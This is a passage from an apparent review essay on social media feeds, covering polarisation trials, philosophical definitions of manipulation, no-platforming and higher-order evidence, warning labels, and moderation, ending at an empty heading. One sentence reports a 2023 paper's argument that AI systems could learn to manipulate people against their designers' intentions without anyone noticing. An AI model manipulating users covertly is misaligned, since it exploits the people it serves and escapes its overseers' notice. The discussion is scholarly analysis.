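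The claim about hostility has better support, but the evidence is stronger for its separate parts than for the claim as a whole. In 2023, Twitter's ranking selected angrier and more hostile tweets than a chronological feed did, including political tweets that users said they would rather not see. On X in 2024, hostile posts made people feel colder towards the other party. Given both findings, one would expect a ranked feed to increase affective polarisation. Two research teams, one on Meta's platforms and the other on X, are the only ones to have compared a complete algorithm with a chronological feed over several weeks. Both tested for this increase, and neither found it.

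One possible reason is that a ranked feed changes many things at once. On X it showed people more posts from activists but also more entertainment, which may weaken the activists' effect. Alternatively, the increase may be real but too small for these trials to detect. The trials could not detect an effect that works through politicians and creators, and testing for one would probably require a platform to change the feeds of whole towns or countries at once.

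## When does exploiting a bias count as manipulation?

The size of an effect in a trial doesn't show whether a feed manipulates its users. A platform can change people's opinions without manipulating them, for example by showing them accurate reports of a scandal, and it can also try a manipulative trick that hardly works.

Exploiting a bias is not by itself manipulation. A platform exploits a bias when the user loses by a standard she would accept on reflection and the company gains from her error, and both can happen by accident. Calling this manipulation adds a claim about how the influence works or what lies behind it, and philosophers disagree about what that claim should be. Some require that the influence be hidden, some that somebody be trying to lead the user astray, and some only that nobody cared whether she had good reasons.

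### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons she can evaluate, while coercion restricts her options. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a coerced person as having only one rational choice left, the one the coercer intends. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a thief who demands "your money or your life". The target of persuasion or coercion usually knows what is happening. Social media companies rarely coerce their users in this sense, since anyone can close the app.

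Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it doesn't require a lie. In one of Sunstein's examples, a seller advertises an air ticket for "just $199" and doesn't mention the fees that bring the total to $299. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one of several forms of manipulation. A feed can keep someone scrolling with only true posts, so defining manipulation as deception would exclude much of what worries critics of platforms.

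The economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a deliberate, non-coercive change to the setting in which people choose, meant to lead them to better choices. Susser and colleagues judge whether a nudge is manipulative by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits or corrects a weakness. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it helps shoppers reflect. Putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. Susser and colleagues add that such a nudge may still do enough good to be justified.

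Defenders of nudging often reply that options have to be arranged somehow, since something has to go at eye level. Platforms can make the same reply, because every feed needs some order and even a chronological one favours certain accounts. The philosopher Robert Noggle answers this defence in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the need for some order doesn't excuse a company for choosing whichever order exploits its users most profitably.

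In everyday speech, and when critics apply it to platforms, "manipulation" is a criticism. Philosophers often prefer a definition that leaves open whether manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb may be doing the right thing, and plays manipulate their audiences' emotions without wronging anyone. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so. If a feed is manipulative under such a definition, critics still have to show that the manipulation is wrong.

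### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same four examples. The last example comes from Graff's *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025).

- Autoplay: A video app starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. The company switched this on for everyone because it increased watch time. One viewer meant to stop at ten and is still watching at eleven.
- The anger feed: A ranking system has learned from one user's behaviour that he stays longer when he is angry, so it shows him posts that anger him. Nobody at the company knows this about him.
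- The requested feed: A user chooses a setting that promises to make her feed as addictive as possible, and it does.
- The invitation: Alice has spent the evening looking at pictures of her friends' parties and feels dissatisfied with her own life. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing of this, messages to ask whether she would like to go to a concert. She says yes, mainly because of her mood.

Hardly anyone would say that Brandon manipulated Alice, so a definition that implies he did is too broad.

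### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her choice. The weaknesses include general biases, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

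This definition fits many worries about platforms, which collect data on individual weaknesses and can adjust what each person sees in real time. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers.

Neither the invitation nor the requested feed is manipulation on this definition, because Brandon doesn't know that Alice is vulnerable, and the user who chose the addictive setting knows what it does. The anger feed covertly targets a weakness, but nobody intends it to. Autoplay is harder to classify. The company switched it on deliberately, and it takes advantage of present bias. The viewer can see the next video starting, but she may not notice how much longer autoplay keeps her watching. Cafeteria customers can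 also see the food without noticing how its placement affects them. If that makes the placement covert, then autoplay is covert for a viewer who doesn't notice its effect on her.

The strongest objection is that people can manipulate others openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects examples from other philosophers. In one, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a man competes with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse, and eventually she does.

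Susser and colleagues suspect that open tactics of this kind are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They argue that someone who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other fact. That is often true, but not in the second example, where the recovering alcoholic knows exactly what her colleague is doing and it still works.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how the victim responds. Under this definition, if a customer sees through a car salesman's flattery, the salesman has not manipulated him, however hard he tried. Policymakers might then conclude that they should educate users, which is politically easier than regulating companies. By the same logic, a platform could make its feed less manipulative by publicising how it works, even if users found it just as hard to leave.

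### Leading people into mistakes

In 1996, Noggle originally defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards, whether or not the attempt is secret. A belief should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The standards that count are the manipulator's own, so a person who passes on a false rumour she believes isn't manipulating anyone.

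This definition allows honest appeals to emotion. A vivid description of a famine may make people exactly as sad as the facts warrant, so anger alone doesn't show that a feed is manipulative. A user may be right to be furious about police corruption but not about a clumsy joke, and a model trained on engagement treats both alike. The original definition doesn't cover the anger case, though, because nobody is trying to make the user's emotions unsuitable, and it doesn't cover Brandon's invitation either.

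Noggle found pressure harder to account for, because a parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging and buys a new phone need not hold any false belief or feel any unsuitable emotion. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he therefore broadened his definition of manipulation to any attempt to get someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, as before, or akrasia, which means acting against one's better judgement. He defended this "Mistake Account" at length in a book also called *Manipulation* (2025) and restated it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

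The revision makes it easier to say what is wrong with autoplay. The viewer still watching at eleven may believe nothing false, but she is acting against her decision to stop at ten. The company is manipulating viewers if it keeps autoplay on because it keeps people watching longer than they intended, but not if it only wants to save them a click. The requested feed may also count as manipulation, since the company is trying to keep the user watching after she would rather stop. If so, her consent might make the manipulation harmless, as an audience's consent does at the theatre.

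In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle acknowledges two doubts about the new version and refers to Cohen's work on both. One is whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia. A parent who buys the phone to get a quiet evening may have sensibly judged that the quiet is worth the money. The other is whether the badness of mistakes can explain what is wrong with manipulation, which people often experience as a violation and not just an error.

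Sunstein has changed his definition too. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he counted an influence as manipulative when it did too little to engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Klenk objected that many harmless influences, such as a friend's cheerful greeting, make no attempt to engage deliberation. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein's test is whether an influence respects that capacity. This test probably doesn't count the greeting as manipulative, but it leaves more to individual judgement.

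In *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), published by the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, Sunstein described manipulation as a form of trickery. His example was saying how sad he would be if people disliked his book, which is an open appeal to guilt and hardly a trick. This mismatch supports the doubt he expresses in the book that a single definition can cover every case.

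In the same interview, Sunstein said that people can be manipulated into product traps, and cited the research on students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok. That stretches the word "manipulated", because a student who stays to avoid missing out is reasoning correctly. The student's position is closer to what philosophers call manipulation of a situation. In Joel Rudinow's example, a man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will bring him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him. But the man arranged her predicament on purpose, while a product trap can arise simply because everyone's friends have joined.

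### Careless influence

Klenk drops both secrecy and the wish to mislead. On his definition, a person acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
- he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator does not have to want the person he influences to make a mistake. He would have used the same method whether or not it helped her see a reason.

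To apply the definition to an app, one can ask whether its designers would have chosen a notification even if it showed users no reason to respond. If they would have, because it increases engagement, the notification is manipulative. If they chose it because it reminds people why they wanted to meditate, it isn't. (At one point, Klenk's manuscript gives these answers the other way round, which contradicts the definition.)

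Companies that judge features only by watch time or clicks tend to fail this test. Autoplay is manipulative if the company would have kept it for the watch time alone. The anger feed is manipulative if someone at the company aims to keep users engaged and doesn't care how the system does it, even if nobody there knows about this particular user or about the role of anger. Even the requested feed is probably manipulative, because it picks posts regardless of whether the user has any reason to watch them. Brandon's message is not manipulative, because it tells Alice about the concert, which is the reason to go.

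One objection is that this definition covers too much. Most shops don't care whether a display shows customers reasons to buy, and parents often get small children to do things by whatever means work. Klenk accepts that both can count as manipulation, because he uses the term neutrally and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. His reply is consistent, but it weakens the charge of manipulation. If shops and parents manipulate people every day without doing wrong, a critic who proves that a feed is manipulative in this sense must still show why it is wrong.

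### Can a company or an algorithm intend anything?

Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, argues that accounts of manipulation based on the manipulator's state of mind are hard to apply to social media, because it is unclear whose state of mind that would be. He considers the company, its staff and its algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether groups such as companies have intentions beyond those of their members, and companies control their public statements too carefully for outsiders to infer much from them. Each employee may have done her part without intending or foreseeing the result. The claim that software has intentions is highly controversial.

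This argument works better for some decisions than for others. The anger feed could have arisen without anyone intending it, but managers decide whether to keep a feature once they know what it does. Facebook, for example, had users' ratings of posts when it decided against demoting those that were "bad for the world". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about the means. A company that wants more engagement and has seen evidence like Facebook's could fit that description, even if nobody there wanted users to be worse off.

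*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, we cannot rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people against their designers' intentions and without anyone noticing.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and two colleagues explore a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They point out that a definition based only on the effect on the victim would cover too much. In one of their examples, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud causes a false belief and needless anxiety, but it doesn't manipulate her.

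Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a thing's behaviour, or one of its features, manipulates someone only if that behaviour or feature exists partly because it tends to influence her, or others like her, in that way. The mud would look like a crack whatever effect this had on Jane, and Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood, so neither case meets the condition.

But suppose Brandon has, over the years and without noticing, got into the habit of messaging Alice late on lonely evenings because she tends to say yes then. His timing would now meet the condition, although he still intends nothing by it. A trained ranking system resembles this second Brandon. It shows the angry user more angry posts because such posts have held his attention, and that of people like him, before. Autoplay and the requested feed also meet the condition, since both exist because they keep people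 watching.

Pepp and colleagues' condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, because the influence must also be of the wrong kind. They suggest combining it with an account such as the philosopher Anne Barnhill's, in which manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in their interest. Autoplay would then manipulate only the viewers who had meant to stop.

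Graff considers this a step in the right direction. But he objects that people often cannot explain the output of a complex self-learning algorithm, and that a company should not escape blame for that reason. His objection is weaker for a feed as a whole. X's published formula shows that a post ranks highly because the system predicts certain reactions to it, though outsiders usually can't tell whether those reactions come from a user's anger or his interest in the subject.

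A comparison like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering could help settle such questions by checking whether the feed would change if anger no longer kept the user reading. But running it on a real platform would require the company's help.

Pepp and colleagues also consider the possibility that, even if machines can't strictly manipulate anyone, talking as if they could helps people criticise the developers and work out who is responsible for the harm.

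### A predictable risk to autonomy

In his own solution, Graff takes no position on whether such influence is manipulation. On his "autonomy risk view", an online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from exercising it, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is to blame regardless of its intentions.

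Autonomy here means making one's own choices and shaping one's own life. Graff says it requires that people be able to act for good reasons and that their choices fit reasonably well with their commitments and plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. In Graff's main example, an algorithm shows her pictures of parties and then an advertisement for concert tickets, because it has learned that this sequence works on users like her in the evening. Going to a concert is a good way to spend a night, but if the platform plays on her insecurity evening after evening, she may never learn French, and her evenings will no longer reflect her own plans.

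On this view, Brandon has done nothing wrong, since he couldn't have predicted the effect of his message. Autoplay is wrong if it regularly keeps people from doing what they planned and the company can tell. The anger feed is wrong if the company could have foreseen that its system would find and use weaknesses of this kind. The requested feed may be harmless for someone passing time on a long flight but a serious risk for someone who leaves the setting on for a year.

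All of this assumes that feeds threaten autonomy. Susser and colleagues argued that online technologies manipulate users and so undermine their autonomy. In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that we can't infer a loss of autonomy from the definition of manipulation. They think manipulation may often undermine autonomy, but that we have to check whether it does.

Klenk and Hancock support this with an invented app called Breakthrough, which prompts people to question social expectations and choose their own goals. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends and concentrates on preparing for a triathlon. She has reflected on these choices and endorses them, so she is autonomous by the usual tests, yet Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her. The example isn't decisive, because someone convinced of Cordula's autonomy could conclude that the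 app influenced her strongly without manipulating her. But even if manipulation always reduced autonomy, critics would still need evidence, not just a definition, to show that a particular feed exploits people's weaknesses.

Graff's view faces the same demand. He points out that we can blame someone for exposing a person to asbestos without proving that it caused that person's cancer. He is right, but we know asbestos is dangerous because cancer is more common among people exposed to it. The equivalent for feeds would be evidence that users as a group are less able to act on their reasons and plans than they would be without the feeds. Graff agrees that his argument depends on people being generally more autonomous away from these feeds, but he offers mostly illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to future work.

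The best support so far for the claim of manipulation is probably Allcott and colleagues' estimate of how much social media use comes from self-control problems, because it compares people's behavior with their own plans. But it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking or autoplay. The trials that isolated ranking mainly measured political opinions and feelings, which can change without any loss of autonomy.

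### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Autoplay | Anger feed | Requested feed | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Unclear, as the feature is visible but its effect may not be | No, unless someone intends it | No | No |
| Attempt to cause a mistake | Yes, if the company wants viewers to override their own plans | No, unless someone attempts it | Possibly, but with consent | No |
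| Careless influence | Yes, if the company cares only about watch time | Yes, if the company cares only about engagement | Probably, but it may be harmless | No |
| Influence explained by its effect | Yes, if it works against the viewer's interests | Yes, if the anger is unsuitable and works against his interests | Yes, if it works against her interests | No |
| Predictable risk to autonomy | Wrong if it regularly defeats people's plans | Wrong if the company could foresee and avoid it | Depends on her other plans | Not wrong |

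The accounts differ most on the anger feed, mainly because they differ on the role of intention. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a manipulator would call the feed a harmful accident, while someone who looks at why the feed behaves as it does could call it manipulation from the start.

This disagreement matters less once people at the company learn that the system keeps certain users on the platform by making them needlessly angry. If they leave it unchanged to avoid losing engagement, they are knowingly profiting from a weakness that those users can't easily see, which comes close to manipulation even on the strictest definition. Evidence of what staff knew, and why they decided as they did, can therefore matter as much as measurements of the feed.

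A user who consents to an addictive feed on Monday may not want it on Friday. If she can easily turn it off, leaving it on is some evidence that she still wants it, but the evidence is weak if the feed is as addictive as the company promised. In his interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, Sunstein described services that people can join with one click but can leave only after repeated, inconvenient steps. If the feed were that hard to turn off, her original request would do little to excuse the company.

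## What do users infer when a contested figure is kept, promoted or removed?

A platform's treatment of a speaker can influence people who never hear him speak. Someone who learns that YouTube has banned a doctor, or who keeps seeing his videos at the top of her feed, may take that as information about how far to trust him. She is sometimes right to do so, depending on how the company made the decision, which she usually doesn't know.

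### The credibility of an invited speaker

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy begins with an everyday example of higher-order evidence. Two friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out that they owe £34 each while the other gets £36. They are about equally good at arithmetic, so each should become less confident and check the sum again, even though neither has found a mistake. If the sum were difficult and one of them had a doctorate in mathematics, the other should defer to her.

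Levy argues that an invitation from a university, a newspaper or a prestigious conference is evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere and has an opinion worth hearing, because these venues choose a few people from a large crowd. The evidence is stronger if the venue is prestigious and people believe it chooses carefully.

His next premise is that argument cannot easily remove this evidence. Suppose a university invites a climate change sceptic, and a scientist in the audience refutes her claims. The university's decision to invite her still counts as evidence in her favour, and inviting a second speaker for balance doesn't remove it either. The invitation would be much weaker evidence if people learned that the sceptic had given the university a large donation, or that she was the dean's cousin.

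If the speaker is wrong, the invitation creates misleading evidence that is hard to correct, which Levy concludes is a reason not to invite her. He doesn't think this reason is always decisive, since he also values free speech. He rejects the assumption that people who want to exclude a speaker must be refusing to look at evidence. In the longer *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019), Levy argues that it can be reasonable to avoid creating misleading higher-order evidence. One uncomfortable consequence is that personal attacks become relevant. If an oil company pays a speaker, that doesn't refute his arguments, but it does affect how much weight people should give his invitation.

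In the comments on Daily Nous' *Epistemology and Free Speech*, the philosopher Sophie Horowitz objected that the argument is hard to use. If a speaker is well qualified, her opponents should be less sure that she is wrong, and if she is poorly qualified, they can object to that without mentioning her conclusion. Levy replied that he was confident the physicist Freeman Dyson was wrong about climate change, whatever Dyson's credentials. Horowitz answered that this confidence should rest on the many other qualified people who had looked at the same data and disagreed with Dyson. She accepted that inviting someone with a rare view can make it look typical of the field. Another commenter added that excluding a view can make it look rarer than it is.

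Horowitz's objection is a practical problem for platforms, because their moderators are seldom experts on vaccines or monetary policy. Moderators could follow the majority of experts, which works best on settled questions. But *Not up for debate*, a 2026 article about universities, points out reasons to exclude speakers on unsettled questions and reasons not to exclude them on settled ones. An invitation may well sway people more on an unsettled question, because they have less other evidence to weigh against it.

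### From a soapbox to a recommendation

Levy's argument has an important limit for social media, because people who select themselves as speakers gain no credibility by it. A man who climbs onto a soapbox in Hyde Park gains no authority, and passers-by may take him for a crank. Levy puts YouTube in the same category because users upload the videos themselves. He contrasts it with Netflix and Amazon, which choose what they offer, though not very selectively. Both carried *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary claiming that root-canal treatment causes cancer, and so lent it a little credibility.

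On this argument, just having an account is not evidence in a speaker's favour, so the argument gives a platform no reason to close one. But platforms also recommend speakers. When YouTube shows someone a video from a channel they don't follow, its recommender system has picked that video from a huge number of others, so the recommendation looks somewhat like an invitation to speak at a conference. However, the system picks videos for the reactions it predicts, while a conference is supposed to choose speakers for what they know.

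People easily overlook this difference when they use search engines. Most click on one of the first few results and read little else, so they may come away with a single claim and report that "Google told me". In doing so, they treat the top result as a recommendation and the recommendation as an assurance that the page is true, but neither inference is safe. A friend who sends a video with the message "you'll find this interesting" may disagree with all of it. Google has encouraged the confusion by sometimes describing its ranking in terms of relevance and usefulness, and sometimes in terms of expertise and trustworthiness.

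If people rely on rankings as they rely on testimony, search companies should arguably meet some of the standards that apply to a witness, such as correcting errors when others point them out. Habgood-Coote argues in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology* that search engines classify information rather than testify. A library, similarly, can shelve a book under astrology without endorsing its claims. He may be right about what search engines do, but users can still mistake a classification for an endorsement.

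Users are probably less tempted to treat prominence as a sign of credibility on a social feed than in search results. They haven't asked a question, so the top post doesn't look like an answer, and they may know that other people's feeds are different. But the mistake could mislead them more when the figure is contested. X's ranking formula rewards predicted replies, including angry ones, so a speaker can rise because many people dispute what he says, and users who take his prominence as a sign of credibility mistake those objections for approval.

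### How far should a decision change a user's mind?

Suppose a user thinks that one in five of the people who give medical advice on a platform are reliable. She comes across one she knows nothing about, so she gives him a 20% chance of being reliable. She then learns of a decision about him, such as a ban or an invitation. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

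Odds after = odds before × P(decision | reliable) / P(decision | unreliable)

The last part of the formula compares how often reliable and unreliable speakers receive that decision. If both groups receive it equally often, it should not affect her estimate.

In an example with invented figures, 200 of 1,000 speakers are reliable and the other 800 are not. A medical conference invites 30% of the reliable speakers and 10% of the unreliable ones. The platform bans 5% of the reliable speakers and 20% of the unreliable ones. Its recommender system promotes 25% of each group, because it selects speakers by predicted reactions, which are unrelated to reliability in this example.

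| What the user learns | Reliable speakers | Unreliable speakers | Chance that he is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond his posts | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The conference invited him | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| The platform promotes him | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| The platform has not banned him | 190 | 640 | 23% |
| The platform has banned him | 10 | 160 | 6% |

The invitation more than doubles the probability that he is reliable. Avoiding a ban raises it by only three percentage points, because the platform leaves most speakers alone, reliable or not. A ban is strong evidence that he is unreliable, although ten of the 170 people the platform has banned are reliable.

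Promotion should not change the user's estimate. But if she assumes that the platform promotes people as carefully as the conference invites them, she will raise her estimate from 20% to 43%. She is then 23 points too confident, even if nobody has told her anything false.

Avoiding a ban would mean more on a stricter platform. If the company banned 90% of the unreliable speakers and still only 5% of the reliable ones, 190 reliable and 80 unreliable speakers would remain, and each would have a 70% chance of being reliable. Users would be better informed overall, but the 80 unreliable speakers the company missed would look far more credible than before.

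Letting someone back can cancel the effect of a ban on what users infer about that person, but only if the company reconsiders each case on its merits. Suppose the original platform reviews its 170 bans and restores eight of the ten reliable speakers and 32 of the 160 unreliable ones. A restored speaker again has a 20% chance of being reliable. If a new owner lets all 170 back instead, the chance stays at 6%, because the owner didn't separate reliable speakers from unreliable ones.

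Real decisions are harder to interpret because companies also ban people for harassment, spam and threats, and an abusive person can still be correct. If a company bans reliable and unreliable speakers equally often for abuse, such a ban is not evidence about whether their claims are accurate. A user who treats it as evidence makes the same kind of mistake as one who trusts a speaker because the company promoted them.

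### What a missing warning implies

When a strict platform bans some speakers, the ones it missed gain credibility. Psychologists have tested a similar effect with warning labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) point out that when fact-checkers label only some false stories, a missing label can mean either that nobody has checked the story or that somebody has and found it true. A reader who gives any weight to the second possibility should trust unlabelled stories more than she would if there were no labels.

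In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw the warning that Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group without warnings gave false headlines an average accuracy score of 0.220. The other group gave false headlines 0.187 when they carried the warning and 0.229 when they didn't. Both differences from the first group were small, and the increase was less than a third the size of the decrease. Of the participants asked about the headlines without warnings, 21.5% said they thought fact-checkers had verified them.

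The second experiment used a more noticeable label, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said they were willing to share political content on social media. Without labels, they would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were labelled, they would have considered sharing 16.1% of the labelled ones and 36.2% of the unlabelled false headlines.

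Labels still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall here, to an average of about 21%. But if the two effects stayed the same size, a platform that labelled fewer than about a third of its false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Readers who know that most stories go unchecked have less reason to take a missing label as approval.

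A third group saw "TRUE" on most of the true headlines as well, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabelled ones. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. This supports David Rand, one of the researchers, who told MIT News that the original inference "is actually perfectly rational". Participants seem to have treated a missing label as a sign of accuracy only when it could mean that the headline had passed a check.

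These experiments tested labels on headlines, so they show only indirectly how people might react to bans on speakers. Users also notice fewer bans than labels, since a banned speaker stops appearing. If the effect carries over, a few well-publicised bans could make the remaining speakers seem vetted. The remedy would be harder to apply to speakers, because a platform that marked some as approved would be vouching for them. When it approved the wrong one, it would create the same kind of evidence as Levy's university.

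### Power over the evidence

Removing posts can also weaken the evidence still available to users, even if every removal is correct. Someone without medical training can't assess drug trials, but she can notice that almost every doctor she reads says a certain drug is useless. Their agreement is good evidence because doctors who disagreed were free to say so, and many would have done so if the drug worked. Once moderators start removing posts that support the drug, she might see the same agreement even if many doctors think it works.

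Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she starts out undecided, at 50%. Without any removals, she would have an 80% chance of seeing near-unanimous agreement that the drug is useless if it really is, and a 5% chance if it works. Seeing such agreement should therefore make her 94% sure that the drug is useless. If the moderators' policy raises those chances to 95% and 60%, the same agreement should make her only 61% sure.

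The drug in this example may well be useless, and the moderators may have removed only errors. Her evidence is still weaker, because they might also have removed correct dissent if the drug had worked. If she knew they would leave correct dissent alone, the 60% would fall back towards 5% and the problem would mostly disappear. But that is hard for her to know, because moderators are often neither medical experts nor open to outside scrutiny. A medical journal also filters what people read, but experts judge the work and other experts can criticise its decisions.

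Removing fakes, by contrast, makes genuine recordings more informative. On a platform full of forged videos, a recording of a politician taking a bribe proves little. The same removal policy can therefore make individual posts better evidence while making apparent agreement among users worse evidence. The balance probably favours removing forged videos, which moderators can often identify without taking sides on a scientific question, but the case for banning a qualified dissenter is weaker.

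Hidden moderation has the same drawback, because a user who suspects that a platform demotes dissenters can't tell how many she is missing. Leaving everything up would not solve the problem either, because bots and organised groups can also create a false appearance of agreement.

### Bans as proof of suppressed truth

A user who distrusts the moderators may even treat a ban as evidence that the speaker is reliable. Suppose she believes that the platform bans 20% of reliable speakers, for telling inconvenient truths, and only 5% of unreliable ones. By the same rule as before, a ban raises her estimate that the medical speaker is reliable from 20% to 50%. Another user, who trusts the moderators, lowers his estimate to 6%. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the company, but their estimates are now 44 points apart.

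Companies try to earn trust by relying on the authority of others. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, cites Facebook's Oversight Board, Twitter's Trust and Safety Council and the platforms' reliance on the World Health Organization during the Covid-19 pandemic. This works only with people who already trust those bodies. Others may see the same health advice as propaganda, and the essay argues that some of this distrust is reasonable, for example among African Americans, whom medical institutions have excluded and experimented on. Meta has since replaced outside fact-checkers with community notes, which give users' opinions priority over those of experts.

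One reason to let even absurd speakers be heard is that excluding them may backfire. Veber (2021), in *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, defends inviting a flat-earther to a university. He chose this example because almost everyone agrees that the view is false and fairly harmless, which leaves only the question of whether people would learn anything. Flat-earthers argue, for instance, that sailors can see certain lighthouses from distances at which the curve of the earth should hide them. Most people know that the conclusion is false, but few could say where the argument goes wrong. To find the error, they would have to learn some geometry and how the atmosphere bends light. They would then understand better why the earth is round and be less likely to doubt it when they heard another clever argument.

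Veber also answers Levy. He accepts that an invitation normally lends a speaker some credibility, but thinks it lends little, because universities often invite celebrities and pundits to fill a hall. An institution can also cancel the effect by explaining that it invited the speaker so that people could practise finding his mistakes. In 2002, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited Gene Ray, who called himself the wisest man on earth, to present his "Time Cube" theory of the universe. The invitation was a prank, and anyone who looks up the theory stops being impressed by the invitation. Flat-earthers, meanwhile, cite their exclusion from scientific debate as the best sign that they are right.

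The case for hosting is stronger on a campus than on a platform. A university can put an expert on the stage to reply, and the audience hears why it invited the speaker. On social media, a clip of the speaker at the lectern can circulate without the reply or the explanation. The ranking system also has no educational purpose, since it would promote the lighthouse argument for its predicted replies whether or not anyone found the mistake. However, a platform that merely hosts the flat-earther has not selected him, so by Levy's own reasoning hosting gives him no credibility to cancel.

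In reply to a reader of his essay, Levy agreed that speakers can use a ban as higher-order evidence for their own views. But he noted that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just so they could say they had taken part. He wrote that whether a ban or a platform gives a speaker more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from issue to issue.

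### Does the venue matter to listeners?

Bolet and Foos (2025), in *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, tested part of this question in an experiment using recordings based on real Sky News interviews with extreme-right activists in Britain and Australia. The British interview was with Tommy Robinson, a co-founder and former leader of the English Defence League (University of Essex, *Platforming right wing views helps normalise them*, 2025). Participants heard either an interview or a weather report. The researchers also randomly attributed the recording to either Sky News or YouTube.

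In both countries, people who heard a journalist interview the activist without challenging him agreed more with his statements than people who heard a weather report, and thought that more of the public agreed with him. Bolet and Foos had predicted larger effects when participants believed the recording came from Sky News, a well-known broadcaster, than when they believed it came from YouTube, but the effects were similar. Bolet and Foos conclude that hearing the activist mattered more than any legitimacy the channel gave him.

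This result is some evidence against Levy's argument, which implies that an appearance on a selective news channel should count for more than a video on YouTube. It doesn't refute the argument, because both groups heard a journalist interviewing the activist, so somebody had evidently chosen him in either case. The attribution may also have made little impression compared with the interview. Nobody in the experiment learned that a platform had banned or promoted the activist, so the result doesn't show how people would have interpreted those decisions.

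In Britain, some participants heard a version in which the interviewer robustly challenged Robinson. The challenge damaged his reputation, and the interview's effect on their own views subsided. They still perceived more public support for his views than the weather group did, though the effect was smaller than after the unchallenged interview. This only partly fits Levy's claim that criticism fails to remove the effect of an invitation. Some of the impression of popularity remained, but Levy's claim was about a speaker's credibility, which is closer to the reputation that Robinson lost.

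## What happens to audiences when contested figures are removed or let back?

A ban changes what people see and what they infer about the speaker. Supporters of a ban expect the speaker's audience to shrink and calm down, while critics expect the ban to make him a martyr or drive his followers somewhere worse. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly by counting posts, views and searches, which measure reach, and by scoring the tone of what followers write. They have rarely asked followers what they believe or recorded what followers do offline. People may stop posting about a conspiracy theory but still believe it, or believe it without ever acting on it.

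### Attention to the banned speaker

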